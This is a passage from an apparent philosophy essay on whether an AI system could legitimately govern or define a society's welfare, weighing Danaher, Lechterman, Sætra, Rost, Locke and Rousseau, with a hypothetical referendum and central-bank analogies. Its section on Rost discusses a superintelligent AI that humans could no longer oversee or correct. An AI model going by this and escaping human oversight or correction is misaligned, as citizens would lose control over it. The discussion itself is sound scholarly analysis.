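Even if Mulligan is right, the third step still needs support, most directly from instrumentalism, the view that a procedure is legitimate solely because of its results. Danaher rejects the pure form of this view because it could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever cruelty made a verdict more accurate. He also rejects the view that only procedure matters, since it could justify a respectful process that clearly led to a bad decision. He thinks results and procedure both matter. On a mixed view like his, a machine's better judgment counts in its favour, but someone has to weigh it against whatever the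 procedure lacks.

### Objections that a machine might escape

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. Several familiar objections do seem to depend on the rulers being human. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, groups some of them under the label "technocrats are people, too".

One objection, known as the demographic objection, is that extra votes for people with university degrees would favour the social groups that get more degrees. Gibbons, in *Are there demographic objections to democracy*, describes a version on which politically knowledgeable people may have other traits that make their decisions worse. He argues that the same reasoning applies beyond its usual target. Another version holds that epistocracy would help people already well off and harm those who are not. *Does the Demographic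 Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* replies that some forms of epistocracy escape this problem, and that the objection to the others relies on questionable empirical assumptions.

A machine has no degree and belongs to no social class. Donahue's imagined AI is also, by definition, more likely to be right than any human, so it cannot have biases bad enough to cancel that advantage. A real system could have such biases, because particular people choose its example answers and rate its output, and Sætra accepts that human faults often reappear in algorithms. The demographic objection would then apply to the developers and raters.

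The political scientist Robert Dahl had a different objection to what he called guardianship, rule by a class of people with superior knowledge. According to Rost, Dahl thought it practically impossible for anyone to have the knowledge and virtue that guardians would need, and pointed out that no identifiable group had shown them. A sufficiently advanced AI might appear to have the necessary knowledge. It would then be unclear whether Dahl's objection applies to guardianship itself or only to human guardians.

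The objection from equality is that giving some people more power implies that they are wiser or worth more than others. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman tests this objection on an imaginary AI ruler he calls the algocrat. It has read everything ever digitised and knows what citizens want, but it is not bound by their preferences. It decides which ones deserve attention and relies on its own judgment about justice and the common good, so it defines the general welfare.

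Lechterman thinks that people who value democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand power to an algocrat once it could reliably do better. He suspects that the objection from equality may not remove this obligation. The algocrat is not a person, does not live among the citizens and has none of the privileges of a ruling class, so obeying it need not make any citizen inferior to another. The same gap appeared in the accounts of democracy as a protection against subordination to other people.

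Estlund's reply that being an expert does not make someone the boss still applies to an AI system. A citizen can agree that the machine is clever, unbiased and belongs to no social class, and still ask what gives it the right to decide.

### What a people could no longer do

Because an AI escapes the usual objections, Donahue uses it to look for a deeper fault that every form of epistocracy shares. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection argues that under epistocracy, a people as a body would not have adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.

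British voters and politicians set up the National Health Service in the 1940s, so the country can count it as something it did. If an AI ruler had designed and imposed the same service, patients would have had the same care and a kind nurse would have deserved the same credit, but the country would not itself have decided to look after strangers at public expense.

Lechterman describes a related argument from other philosophers that having a voice in politics lets people see their society as something they have made. On this view, people would feel alienated from a world run by AI even if it reliably served their interests. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and he thinks many people might give it up in return for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

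Donahue's objection must also be weighed against the benefits of better decisions. Losing the chance of shared achievement is a reason not to appoint the machine, but a person who would die without medicine that the machine would have funded might ask why the country's moral record should come first. The objection therefore makes a stronger case for valuing democracy than for saying that an AI ruler could never have a right to rule. To support the second claim, Donahue would need to hold that a people is entitled to the chance of moral achievement, however much worse its decisions would be.

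The objection looks weaker if the people chose the AI themselves. Suppose they did so by referendum, after years of argument about how badly they had been governing. Recognising their own limits and finding a better judge would be something of an achievement, just as a man who gives his car keys to a friend before a party deserves some credit for getting home safely.

A man who gives a friend his car keys deserves less credit for what follows if the friend keeps them for good and decides where they go. Similarly, citizens who gave a machine authority by referendum would make only that first decision, and the machine would make the later ones. People born afterward would not even have voted in the referendum. A vote every few years on whether to renew the arrangement would help, because citizens would have to keep judging whether the machine's idea of welfare was a good one. But the more seriously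 they did this, the more the machine would be proposing definitions of welfare for them to accept or reject, rather than setting the definition itself.

How much authority a country hands over also matters. A country that let a machine set only severity weights could still achieve a great deal in its schools, its prisons and its treatment of refugees. Donahue's objection is strongest against an algocrat that defines all of welfare, with no date set for returning that authority.

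### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's own case against algocracy is that human reason may be unable to follow how the systems work. He sets aside the separate complaint that governments collect data in secret. He argues that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both participation and understanding.

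Danaher illustrates this with Amazon warehouses, where an algorithm put each item wherever there was free shelf space. Books might sit beside kitchenware, and workers needed another algorithm to plot their route to the goods. They knew the company stored things this way because it wasted less and filled orders faster, but no human could keep track of the scheme. He fears that public decisions could go the same way. Governments would start with simple systems that worked well and gradually come to depend on ones that nobody understood.

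Danaher argues that respect for people as moral equals requires that they be able to examine and challenge the factors a system relies on, though not every line of its code. Telling taxpayers only that the software looks for likely evaders is therefore not enough. He sees three obstacles to this scrutiny: companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm is built on many older ones.

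Chomanski (2022) argues in *Legitimacy and automated decisions* that a system can be open to inspection and still be too hard for most people to understand. He imagines a city that must consult the public before it changes a law, and that invites everyone to a meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter. The city could not claim to have consulted its residents. Similarly, a government cannot call an algorithm comprehensible because anyone with years of training could understand it. The burden of getting that training would fall hardest on poor people, who are often the ones these systems make decisions about.

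One proposed remedy is to tell people what would have changed the result, for instance that they would have got a loan if they had earned twice as much. Chomanski points out that they would still need technical skill to know whether to trust the explanation. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both such explanations and transparency create problematic relationships of dependence between AI experts, officials and the public.

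Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues for a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Those in power can meet this requirement only if they can explain their decisions. Whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience needs it for, and citizens need it to judge whether someone is using power rightfully. An explanation that helps one patient with an appeal may not be enough, because Lazar thinks the powerful owe this explanation to the whole political community.

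If an AI system set a severity weight of 1.7, citizens would need to know how it arrived at the figure, who shaped its training and who authorized it to set the weight. Better methods of explaining models could help only with the first question.

The philosopher Mikhail Volkov thinks that Danaher's argument oversimplifies. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), he argues that opacity removes legitimacy only because it leads to further wrongs, in which rulers violate the public's rights or fail in their obligations to it. For example, a minister who hides her reasons may leave a patient with no fair way to appeal. But an algorithm does not seem to have obligations of this kind. Volkov concludes that the standards people use for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

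If Volkov is right about opacity, much depends on who is governing. On Stone and Mittelstadt's view, people hold the power of an automated system, and the ministry that installed it would still owe patients a fair appeal. By choosing a system that made appeals pointless, the ministry would wrong patients even if the software could not. Volkov's argument applies most strongly to a machine that no person or institution answers for. Lazar's requirement would still be a problem for such a machine, because it concerns what citizens can find out. The ruler's lack of duties does not help citizens who cannot tell whether it is legitimate.

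Rost thinks the difficulty is more basic, because theories of legitimacy assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls requires that citizens be able to follow their government's reasons, Pettit that they notice when an interference is arbitrary, and Raz that they be able to check an authority's track record. Parliaments can leave interest rates to a central bank because they can monitor the bank and take the power back. Rost argues that a machine far more intelligent than any human might reverse this relationship, since it would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it.

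To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited mandate to govern. He applies six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience under stress. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these, by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement resilient. He thinks the other two require new moral theory, because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and would be permanently at the mercy of a more capable power. He also expects safeguards that are normally independent to weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI.

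Rost's test is severe, since a proposal fails if it misses any one of six conditions, and he admits that existing institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly. He is also describing a possible future system, but his argument exposes a tension in the case from competence that applies to less powerful machines too. As a machine's judgment exceeds ours by a wider margin, we have more reason to defer to it but find it harder to check that its judgment really is better. People can defer to a chess program without understanding its moves because they can see that it wins, but they have no comparable way to see that a definition of welfare is right.

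### The case for relying on machines

Danaher does not recommend banning algorithms from government. He thinks they could help understaffed tax offices catch evaders, and he takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated systems might protect minorities from officials' hidden biases. Chomanski goes further and suggests treating a lack of comprehension as a reason to think a decision less legitimate, rather than as proof that it has no legitimacy. The government would then have to justify using an algorithm, and he thinks it often could.

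Chomanski makes the case with stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal trials. Like the real judges in several studies, she is harsher when she is hungry or when her favourite team has unexpectedly lost. A court sage, who stands for an opaque algorithm, starts to advise her. The sage never explains her opinions, but independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts are more accurate with the advice, and Chomanski thinks we should welcome it. In another story, Oona develops a knack for judging that she cannot put into words, and her accuracy improves further. If we would welcome that too, he argues, we should be equally happy for her to reach the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree.

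Chomanski adds that human judges are less transparent than they seem. In one study of bail decisions, judges mentioned a complex set of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but researchers found that they had mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. It would be unfair to reject a machine for failing to give its real reasons if the judge it replaced had not given his either. Voters also know little about how governments reach decisions now, so Chomanski thinks they may have little transparency to lose. According to Sætra, Danaher answers that a problem with present governments is no reason to accept a worse form of it.

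Oona's auditors can do their job because a defendant either committed the crime or did not, but nobody could audit a severity weight that way. Chomanski's argument gives governments a good reason to use opaque systems for forecasts and findings of fact, if the systems are more accurate and no less fair, but it does not extend to defining welfare.

Sætra's defence of AI in politics has three premises. The first is that policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to identify those values. The second is that governments should adopt the policies that best serve them. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain complex areas. He asks the reader to imagine a "magical decision box" that is good enough to do this, and does not claim that present systems are. People give the box goals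 and constraints, and it returns policies. It has consistently beaten human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

He then answers five objections. One is that people need politics to flourish. He replies that few people take much part in it now, and that some readers of Aristotle think Aristotle ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. Another objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that everyone could join in the debate about values, which might be easier to follow than the details of policy. He mentions WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. This reply addresses whether people will see the government as legitimate, which is the objection as he states it. He would need a further argument to show that a debate about values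 gives people all the control they are entitled to.

Sætra rejects the objection that computers should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing, because such a rule would forbid even brake assistance in cars. On transparency, he says that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand, and that they can judge a policy by its results. He responds to the worry that nobody would be accountable by saying that the law could hold the machine's producers responsible, or a human council could supervise it. He also requires backup systems and ways to scale back the machine's role, partly because the companies that build AI usually seek profit.

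These answers are plausible for a machine that works towards a goal people have given it, but much less so for a machine without one. Nobody can judge a policy by its results before deciding which results are good, and a council cannot check whether the machine has done as people wish if the machine decides what they ought to wish for. Sætra accepts this limit and makes his defence conditional on humans keeping the power, through a democratic process, to decide what their fundamental values are and what a good society would be like. In a later talk, according to the University of Oslo, he added that people who think human involvement in politics is important may need new and stronger arguments for it.

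His condition is hard to apply. Suppose voters told a machine to get as much health as possible from the budget while treating severely ill people fairly. That is a fundamental goal, but it leaves open whether severe illness deserves a weight of 1.2 or 1.7. The machine would have to choose a weight before it could optimise anything, and that choice would define part of the general welfare. Voters could set the weight themselves, but that would still leave open how to compare depression with pain, or a child's health with a pensioner's. Sætra agrees with the philosopher Arne Næss that technical questions are also political and that people should judge them by their ultimate values. To meet his condition, then, citizens would have to keep examining the machine's smaller choices for as long as it governed.

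## Whether people can authorise a machine to define their welfare

Suppose a country holds a referendum on giving an AI system the final say over what counts as the general welfare. The campaign lasts two years, both sides get the same money and airtime, and every adult has one vote. Six million people vote yes and four million vote no. From then on, the system publishes a definition of the general welfare and an index that measures progress under it. Ministers must try to raise the index, and no parliament or court may change the definition.

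Citizens took part in the vote as equals, and most of them wanted the system to have this authority. On any theory that gives weight to fair procedure, this gives the losers some reason to accept the result, which they would lack if the army had installed the system. But the voters decided only who should define welfare. They did not vote on a severity weight of 1.7 or on whether to count loneliness as a loss. The system makes those choices later, so its supporters have to show that people can authorise decisions whose content they don't yet know and can't afterwards reject.

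### Dissenters and later generations

The 4 million who voted no did not consent to the arrangement. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the classic reply. Locke argues that if the consent of the majority did not count as the act of the whole, only unanimous consent could. A member who had to obey only the decisions he agreed with would have taken on no new commitment by joining.

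Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, asks how a hundred men who want a master could have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answers that majority rule is itself a convention, which everyone must have accepted at least once. His chapter on *Voting* adds that only the original agreement to form a political community needs unanimity, and that the majority binds everyone else after that. The graver the question, the closer he thinks the vote should come to unanimity, while a majority of one is enough when people must decide at once. Giving away the definition of welfare is about as grave a decision as any, and nobody in the invented country faced a deadline. A 60 per cent majority therefore looks too small by Rousseau's rule, although he gives no figure.

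Every election has losers, so the dissent of the 4 million can't be a decisive objection by itself. But unlike the losers of most elections, they can't try again in five years.

People who were too young to vote, or not yet born, have a stronger complaint. If 2 per cent of the electorate died each year and the same number of young people replaced them, after 34 years half the electorate would never have voted on the system, and the surviving yes voters would make up about 30 per cent of it. Locke quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who held that people consent to a command if their society consented to it earlier and has not since revoked that consent. Most countries with an old constitution rely on something like this argument. But it assumes that the living could revoke the consent.

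Rousseau argues that even if a man could give away his own liberty, he could not give away his children's. He says an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and that it would then no longer be arbitrary.

### Who chose the rules of the vote?

Before the referendum, parliament had to decide who could vote, how to word the question and how large a majority would be enough. It made those choices under an electoral law that an earlier parliament had passed under older rules. If a procedure has authority only because an earlier procedure authorised it, no procedure can be the first to have authority.

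These choices can change the result. The proposal would have failed if parliament had required two-thirds. The number of options matters too. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) contains an example that can be adapted to the referendum. Seven voters rank three candidates for the final say. Four put the machine first, a citizens' assembly second and parliament last. Two prefer the assembly, then parliament, then the machine. One prefers parliament, then the assembly, then the machine. Two respectable counting methods produce different winners from these same rankings. If only first choices count, the machine wins with four votes out of seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the assembly beats the machine by nine points to eight.

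Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe a bootstrapping problem. Any recognisably democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be free and equal, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. If nothing justifies the procedure, its output has no justification either. They think supporters of democratic control have to address this problem, but they don't claim that it refutes the case for such control.

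One way to stop the regress is to say that people are moral equals and so deserve an equal vote, whatever any earlier body decided. That is a moral claim whose support does not come from a procedure, so anyone who relies on it concedes that process alone is not enough. The claim may also count against authorising the system, because it is odd to use people's right to an equal say to justify ending their say over everything the system will decide.

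Another way to justify a procedure is to let other procedures correct it. A parliament elected under a bad electoral law can pass a better one, and campaigners who lost under the old rules may win under the new. No single rule needs to come from a perfectly legitimate process if people can go on changing all of them. This is a good defence of ordinary democratic government, but the referendum's supporters can't use it because they have prevented later procedures from changing the definition of welfare.

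### A year in which life gets worse

Suppose the system's index combines three scores, each out of 100, and the system changes the weights after the third year because it has concluded that health matters more than it first thought.

| Part of the index | Last year | This year | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 60 | 66 | 40% | 50% |
| Income | 60 | 62 | 30% | 30% |
| Time with family and friends | 60 | 48 | 30% | 20% |

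Last year's index was 60 under either set of weights. This year it would have fallen to 59.4 under the old weights, but it rises to 61.2 under the new ones. Meanwhile, 58 per cent of citizens tell pollsters life has got worse.

The citizens may be mistaken, since people forget what last year was like and news coverage focuses on misfortune. The figures may be wrong, or time with family and friends may matter more than the new weights reflect. Researchers can check people's memories and the figures, but they can't use the index to find out whether its own weights are right. They can't use the poll either, because under the referendum law the system also decides whether people's opinion of their lives is part of their welfare.

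Outsiders could still catch some failures. An auditor might find false data or an arithmetic error, or show that the system had broken one of its published rules. But a citizen who thought the system gave too little weight to friendship would have no official standard to appeal to. The system might be right about friendship, but nobody could use its record to show that.

Locke's account of political power explains why this defect is so serious. He describes a legislature's power as a trust, which people grant for certain ends and which is limited by those ends. If the legislature manifestly neglects those ends, it forfeits the power and the people may place it elsewhere. As for who decides whether a trustee has kept the trust, Locke writes, "The people shall be judge." He thinks this won't cause constant upheaval, because people act only when the harm is so great that the majority feel it.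 In the invented year the majority do feel it. But a trustee that defines the end of its own trust can never manifestly neglect that end, so the people have lost their grounds for taking the power back.

### What a people can hand over

If Locke is right, Parliament could not have made this transfer by an ordinary law. He holds that the people delegate to legislators a power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". Later in the book, he says that people have no duty to obey laws made by anyone they have not appointed. Courts also limit what a legislature may delegate.

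The referendum passes this test, because the people themselves appointed the system. Locke even allows them to give a single person the power to make laws. But he argues that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's. A lawmaker must therefore serve the public good and govern by settled laws that people can know in advance. An AI system could do well on the second requirement, since it could publish its definition and keep to it more steadily than ministers do.

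An AI system would have more trouble with Locke's reason for preferring assemblies whose members change. When such an assembly dissolves, its members have to live under the laws they made. Locke thought a monarch or a permanent assembly was likely to develop interests separate from everyone else's. An AI system doesn't live under the rules it sets. For example, it will never need a medicine that was judged too expensive under the severity weight it chose. The firm that trained it also has interests of its own.

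Some of Locke's argument depends on religious premises. He thinks a person can't give away an unlimited power over his life because God never gave him one, and readers who believe their lives are their own won't be persuaded. But the argument from trust requires only that people who grant a power for a purpose keep the right to judge how its holder pursues it.

In *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, Rousseau argues that a people can transmit power but not will. It can say that it wants what a certain man wants today, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself for the future. A people that simply promises to obey "dissolves itself" and stops being a people. A ruler's commands may still count as the general will as long as the people are free to oppose them and do not.

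The claim that a will can't bind itself is too strong. People take out mortgages, and countries sign treaties, because they want to limit what they can do later. But they read the terms first, whereas the voters in the referendum promised to accept definitions that did not yet exist. Rousseau's argument is much more persuasive against a promise of that kind.

Rousseau also imagined something close to the machine. In *The Legislator*, he says that finding the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions and felt none of them. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to concern itself with ours. But Rousseau says that whoever drafts the laws should have no right to enact them. The people cannot give up that right even if they want to, because only a free vote can show whether a proposal matches the general will. He praises Lycurgus,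 who resigned the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws, and the Greek towns that asked foreigners to write theirs. An AI system could likewise draft definitions of welfare, provided the people kept the right to vote on them.

Rousseau saw a danger even in that. He thought ordinary people could not follow a great lawgiver's reasons, so lawgivers had always claimed to speak for the gods, "persuading without convincing". A machine with a reputation for superhuman intelligence might win votes in the same way. Elsewhere he warned that near-unanimous votes can signal servitude, when fear and flattery have replaced discussion.

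### Goals and instruments

Supporters of the referendum can reply that democracies already hand important decisions to bodies that voters can't overrule from day to day. Central banks set interest rates, which affect almost everyone's income. Fischer, in *Central bank independence*, recalls that by 1994 both theory and evidence suggested that more independent central banks deliver better outcomes. Supporters can then argue that if a people can give up control over interest rates for its own good, it can also give up control over the definition of welfare.

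This reply overlooks a distinction that Fischer himself had helped to draw. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) separate goal independence, the freedom to choose the aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. They recommend instrument independence but oppose goal independence, because a central bank faces a trade-off between keeping inflation and output steady, and they think it should not settle that trade-off for itself. If the bank's goals are clear and set from outside, people can hold it to account for reaching them.

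Economists often write the trade-off as a loss that policy should make as small as possible:

loss = (inflation gap)² + λ × (output gap)²

The gaps are the distances, in percentage points, of inflation from its target and of output from its normal level. The number λ (lambda) is the weight given to the output gap relative to the inflation gap. Suppose a rise in oil prices leaves the bank with two options. It can bring inflation back to target at once, leaving an output gap of 2, or do so more slowly, with gaps of 1 in both. Because the gaps are squared, the fast option has a loss of 4λ and the slow one a loss of 1 + λ. If λ is 0.2, the fast option is better, with a loss of 0.8 compared with 1.2. If λ is 0.5, the slow option is better, with a loss of 1.5 compared with 2. A good forecaster can estimate the gaps, but whoever picks λ decides how many people may lose their jobs for the sake of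 steadier prices.

Debelle and Fischer would let the bank set the interest rate but not choose λ. The AI system in the referendum chooses the equivalents of λ and the target, and also decides which gaps belong in the formula. The success of central banks therefore supports a different kind of delegation, in which a machine pursues a definition of welfare that people have given it.

The line between goals and instruments is not always sharp. A central bank told only to keep prices stable has to decide what rate of inflation counts as stable. NICE gives the referendum's supporters a stronger example, since it already has some goal independence in setting severity weights. They may ask why a machine could not have the same power. But NICE works within general aims set by others, and ministers can step in, as they did over its cost threshold. The precedent supports letting a delegate define part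 of a goal while supervised by someone who can take the job back.

### A machine that only reads the public's will

The referendum's supporters may say that their system doesn't impose its own goals. It might interview every citizen, work out what they collectively want and define welfare accordingly. The people would then be setting the goal, using the machine as a tool.

In a working paper, Revel and Pénigaud propose an "AI Reflector", a tool in which people write down their views in their own words, a language model prompts them to think further, and a model then summarises where they agree and disagree. They think such a summary could inform a political community but should never bind it. In their view, there is no pre-existing collective will that a good enough instrument could find. Opinion polls, elections and summaries all give reasonable but fallible pictures of what people want,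 and each picture depends on how it was made. If one picture counted as exactly what the people want, its supporters could dismiss any opponent as arguing against her own will.

They argue against binding use partly because people can't see how a language model weighs what they wrote, whereas people can see that a vote counts each of them equally. They also argue that a model can't be held accountable for its output as an official can, because it produces plausible reasons for whatever it is asked to justify. Both objections are weaker if the formula is simple and published and the ministry that runs the model is accountable for its output.

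Their objection about consent is harder to answer. Legitimacy depends on authorisation that people can withdraw, and Revel and Pénigaud think this authorisation would become unconditional if people believed the machine to be superintelligent, because nobody would seem qualified to disagree. The referendum makes authorisation unconditional even without that belief, because its terms forbid anyone to overrule the system.

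The political philosopher Cristina Lafont reaches a similar conclusion. In a 2019 book against what she calls shortcuts in democracy, she argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. This allows some deference, such as following a decision that they could examine and challenge, but not blind deference. Lafont argues that proposals require blind deference when they ask citizens simply to accept whatever the majority, the experts or a randomly chosen assembly decides. Other scholars have extended her argument to an "algocratic shortcut", in which citizens defer blindly to algorithms because they believe the algorithms are neutral and efficient.

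The referendum combines two of these shortcuts. The losing side has to defer to the majority, and then both sides have to defer to the machine. Robert Goodin has replied to Lafont that some blind deference is unavoidable and that what matters is its degree. That is fair, since nobody can reflect on every regulation. The referendum still does badly by his measure, because it requires deference on the whole of welfare with no end date.

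### Voters or experts?

If a vote can't give a machine unlimited authority over welfare, that doesn't mean voters should choose the machine's values themselves, because experts might choose better. Steingrüber and Baum compare the two options for AI systems in general and think supporters of democratic control have more to prove than they usually admit.

On their account, the case for democratic control starts from uncertainty. If everyone could be sure which values were correct, that would justify building them into a machine. Since nobody can be sure, proponents hope that a vote or a public discussion will supply a political justification in place of a theoretical one. They think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. It depends on four claims: that people can be coerced through an AI system's values, that this coercion would be unjustified, that democratic procedures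 can justify it, and that expert procedures can neither justify nor prevent it.

They illustrate the first claim with an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If everyone has to shop through it, the people who chose its values have taken away a freedom, even though the assistant issues no command. Nobody has coerced customers who can switch to another assistant, so Steingrüber and Baum think experts could avoid coercion without a vote by making sure that several systems with different values are always available.

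This remedy works for shopping but not for the general welfare. A health service, for example, uses one severity weight at a time, so a patient who dislikes it can't switch to another, and her taxes still fund the service. The first claim is therefore easier to defend in the referendum case than for most commercial products.

The second claim faces a difficulty, because someone who is deeply uncertain about values seems poorly placed to be sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the two positions can be compatible, since people may be more certain about some moral claims than others. Experts might also have a method for acting under uncertainty. Under one such method, they score each option under every moral theory, multiply each score by their confidence in that theory and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose they have 60 per cent confidence in a theory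 that gives a severity weight of 1.7 a score of 10 and a weight of 1.2 a score of 6, and 40 per cent confidence in another that gives them scores of 2 and 9. The totals are 6.8 and 7.2, so they choose 1.2. At 70 per cent confidence in the first theory, the totals become 7.6 and 6.9, so they choose 1.7. Patients could reasonably ask who chose the confidence levels and why scores from rival theories are comparable.

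Besides the regress, Steingrüber and Baum have another worry about the third claim, that people who disagree deeply will agree on very little. A definition of welfare limited to what everyone accepts might say that pain is bad but leave the severity weight open. Somebody would then have to set it, and the threat of coercion would return.

They conclude that experts alone or voters alone may not be enough, and they favour combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies. The referendum combines them in an unusual way, because voters choose the expert, who then chooses the values.

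### Recall, expiry and appeal

The referendum's supporters might now offer to let voters repeal the law, make it expire after five years, or give citizens a right to contest the definition. Each change answers some of the objections, but how much it answers depends on easily overlooked details.

A power of repeal gives later generations a say and meets Rousseau's condition that people be free to oppose their rulers. But suppose 60 percent of voters originally support the system and repeal requires two-thirds of the vote. If a third of those supporters change their minds, 60 percent of voters will oppose the system, but it will stay, even though a simple majority rule would let them repeal it. Pettit's requirement of shared control would also rule out letting ministers who like the index decide whether to call a repeal vote.

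An expiring mandate ends unless people renew it, whereas a system subject only to repeal continues until enough people organise against it. An expiry date therefore helps prevent the system from continuing by default, but it does less to prevent dependence. After twenty years of renewals, the ministries might employ nobody who knew how to write a definition of welfare, and voters would have to choose between keeping the machine and facing confusion without it. Locke wrote that a remedy that arrives after people have lost their liberty is "rather Mockery than Relief", and he thought they were therefore entitled to prevent tyranny as well as escape it.

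A right to contest can mean a right to challenge how the definition is applied or the definition itself. A patient might argue that the system has put her in the wrong severity group, or that the weight itself is wrong. If the system hears the second kind of appeal, it is judging its own standard. If a court or an assembly hears it and can substitute another weight, that body has the final say instead of the machine.

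Economists have considered a middle option for central banks. Debelle and Fischer mention a proposal by Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the central banker, but only by accepting a penalty. The banker decides alone in ordinary times and responds more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones. A similar rule for the AI system might let parliament replace the system's definition of welfare, but only after a public debate and a recorded vote. This would stop ministers from quietly changing a weight because an election was near, while parliament would keep its authority over the goal.

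Voters can remove a parliament, but until they do, it has real authority, including authority over goals. An AI system with a five-year mandate could have authority in the same limited sense if it stayed within its mandate, so people who can remove a machine have not necessarily kept all the authority themselves. Such a mandate would be permissible under Locke's argument from trust. Rousseau would object, but he held that the sovereign cannot be represented except by itself, which also rules out lawmaking by elected representatives. Readers who accept parliaments therefore can't rely on his argument without saying what makes a machine worse. They could point out that members of parliament have to live under their own laws and answer questions about them, and that any citizen can stand against them at the next election.

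A renewal vote is due in the bad year, when the index rises but 58 per cent of citizens say life has got worse. If voters may consult only the index, they will be judging the machine by its own standard, and the vote will be a formality. They need surveys and statistics that the system does not control, and politicians who are free to campaign against its definition. They also need the power to end the mandate simply because they reject the machine's definition of a good year. Voters with those powers can let a machine define their welfare for a few years, but they keep the final say that the original referendum promised to the machine.

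## Arguments from the limits of machine judgment

Even if voters could later end a machine's mandate, the machine would make judgments about welfare while the mandate lasted. Some critics doubt that a machine can make such judgments well. Others think its judgments would have no authority over people, however good they were. Good test results might persuade the first group but not the second.

### Judgment and calculation

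In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. He accepted that a computer could make a judge's rulings and might sometimes reach the correct one. But he thought its grounds would be ones that no human being should be willing to accept, because it had not lived a human life. His main objection therefore applies even to a machine that judges well.

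Weizenbaum's objection is much stronger against a machine that defines welfare than against one that forecasts it. One reply to the objection is that people often accept help from strange sources. A doctor might rely on a dog that reacts to the smell of a tumour without knowing what the dog noticed, but a biopsy can show whether the dog was right. Nobody can test a severity weight that way, so people have to judge it by the reasons for it.

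In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both computer science and philosophy, calls what computers do well "reckoning". He reserves "judgment" for thinkers who are committed to the world itself, not just to their picture of it, and who care whether they have got it right. A system that only reckons could raise a welfare index year after year without caring whether the index still matched people's lives. Smith doubted that more data and computing power would turn reckoning into judgment, but he did not claim that no machine could ever have judgment.

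Aristotle's account of equity helps explain what calculation might miss. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he points out that laws are general, so some cases will not fit what the lawmaker had in mind. Equity means correcting the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. Suppose a new medicine treats people in their seventies who have lived in pain for forty years. NICE's severity tests measure the health patients stand to lose from now on, so those forty years are not counted. A thoughtful committee might conclude that a rule meant to help the worst off should help these patients too. A program that only applied the rule would give them no extra weight for their past.

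A language model can do more than apply a written rule, and it might well point out the forty years of pain. Critics reply that it would still be calculating. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) discusses Delphi, a system trained on more than 1.7 million moral judgments from people across the United States. Delphi answered that it was wrong to kill a tyrant, but okay when the question spelled "tyrant" with a capital T. The paper quotes the philosopher Daniel Stader, who concludes that Delphi has no reasons for its answers, only data and statistics.

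Delphi is an old system, and developers can fix a mistake over a capital letter. Stader's conclusion would apply equally to a system that never made mistakes. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) gives the best reply to that wider claim. It argues that if the problem is that nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules, then the problem is with how engineers program machines, and a machine that did not depend on such rules could deliberate much as people do.

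Aristotle says a judge should correct a law in cases it did not foresee by deciding as the lawmaker would have, which requires a lawmaker whose purpose the judge can carry out. A machine applying people's definition of welfare could try to infer what they would have wanted for patients with forty years of pain, but if it had written the definition itself, it would have only its own earlier choices to consult. Appeals to a human panel would help with unforeseen cases if somebody noticed them, but the panel would also need to know the definition's purpose.

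### Acting for moral reasons

Some philosophers accept that a machine might always do the right thing, but object that it would not act for the right reasons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) developed this argument about weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted an objection that would still hold if the technology improved. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) explains that they thought existing objections depended too much on technical shortcomings that might not last.

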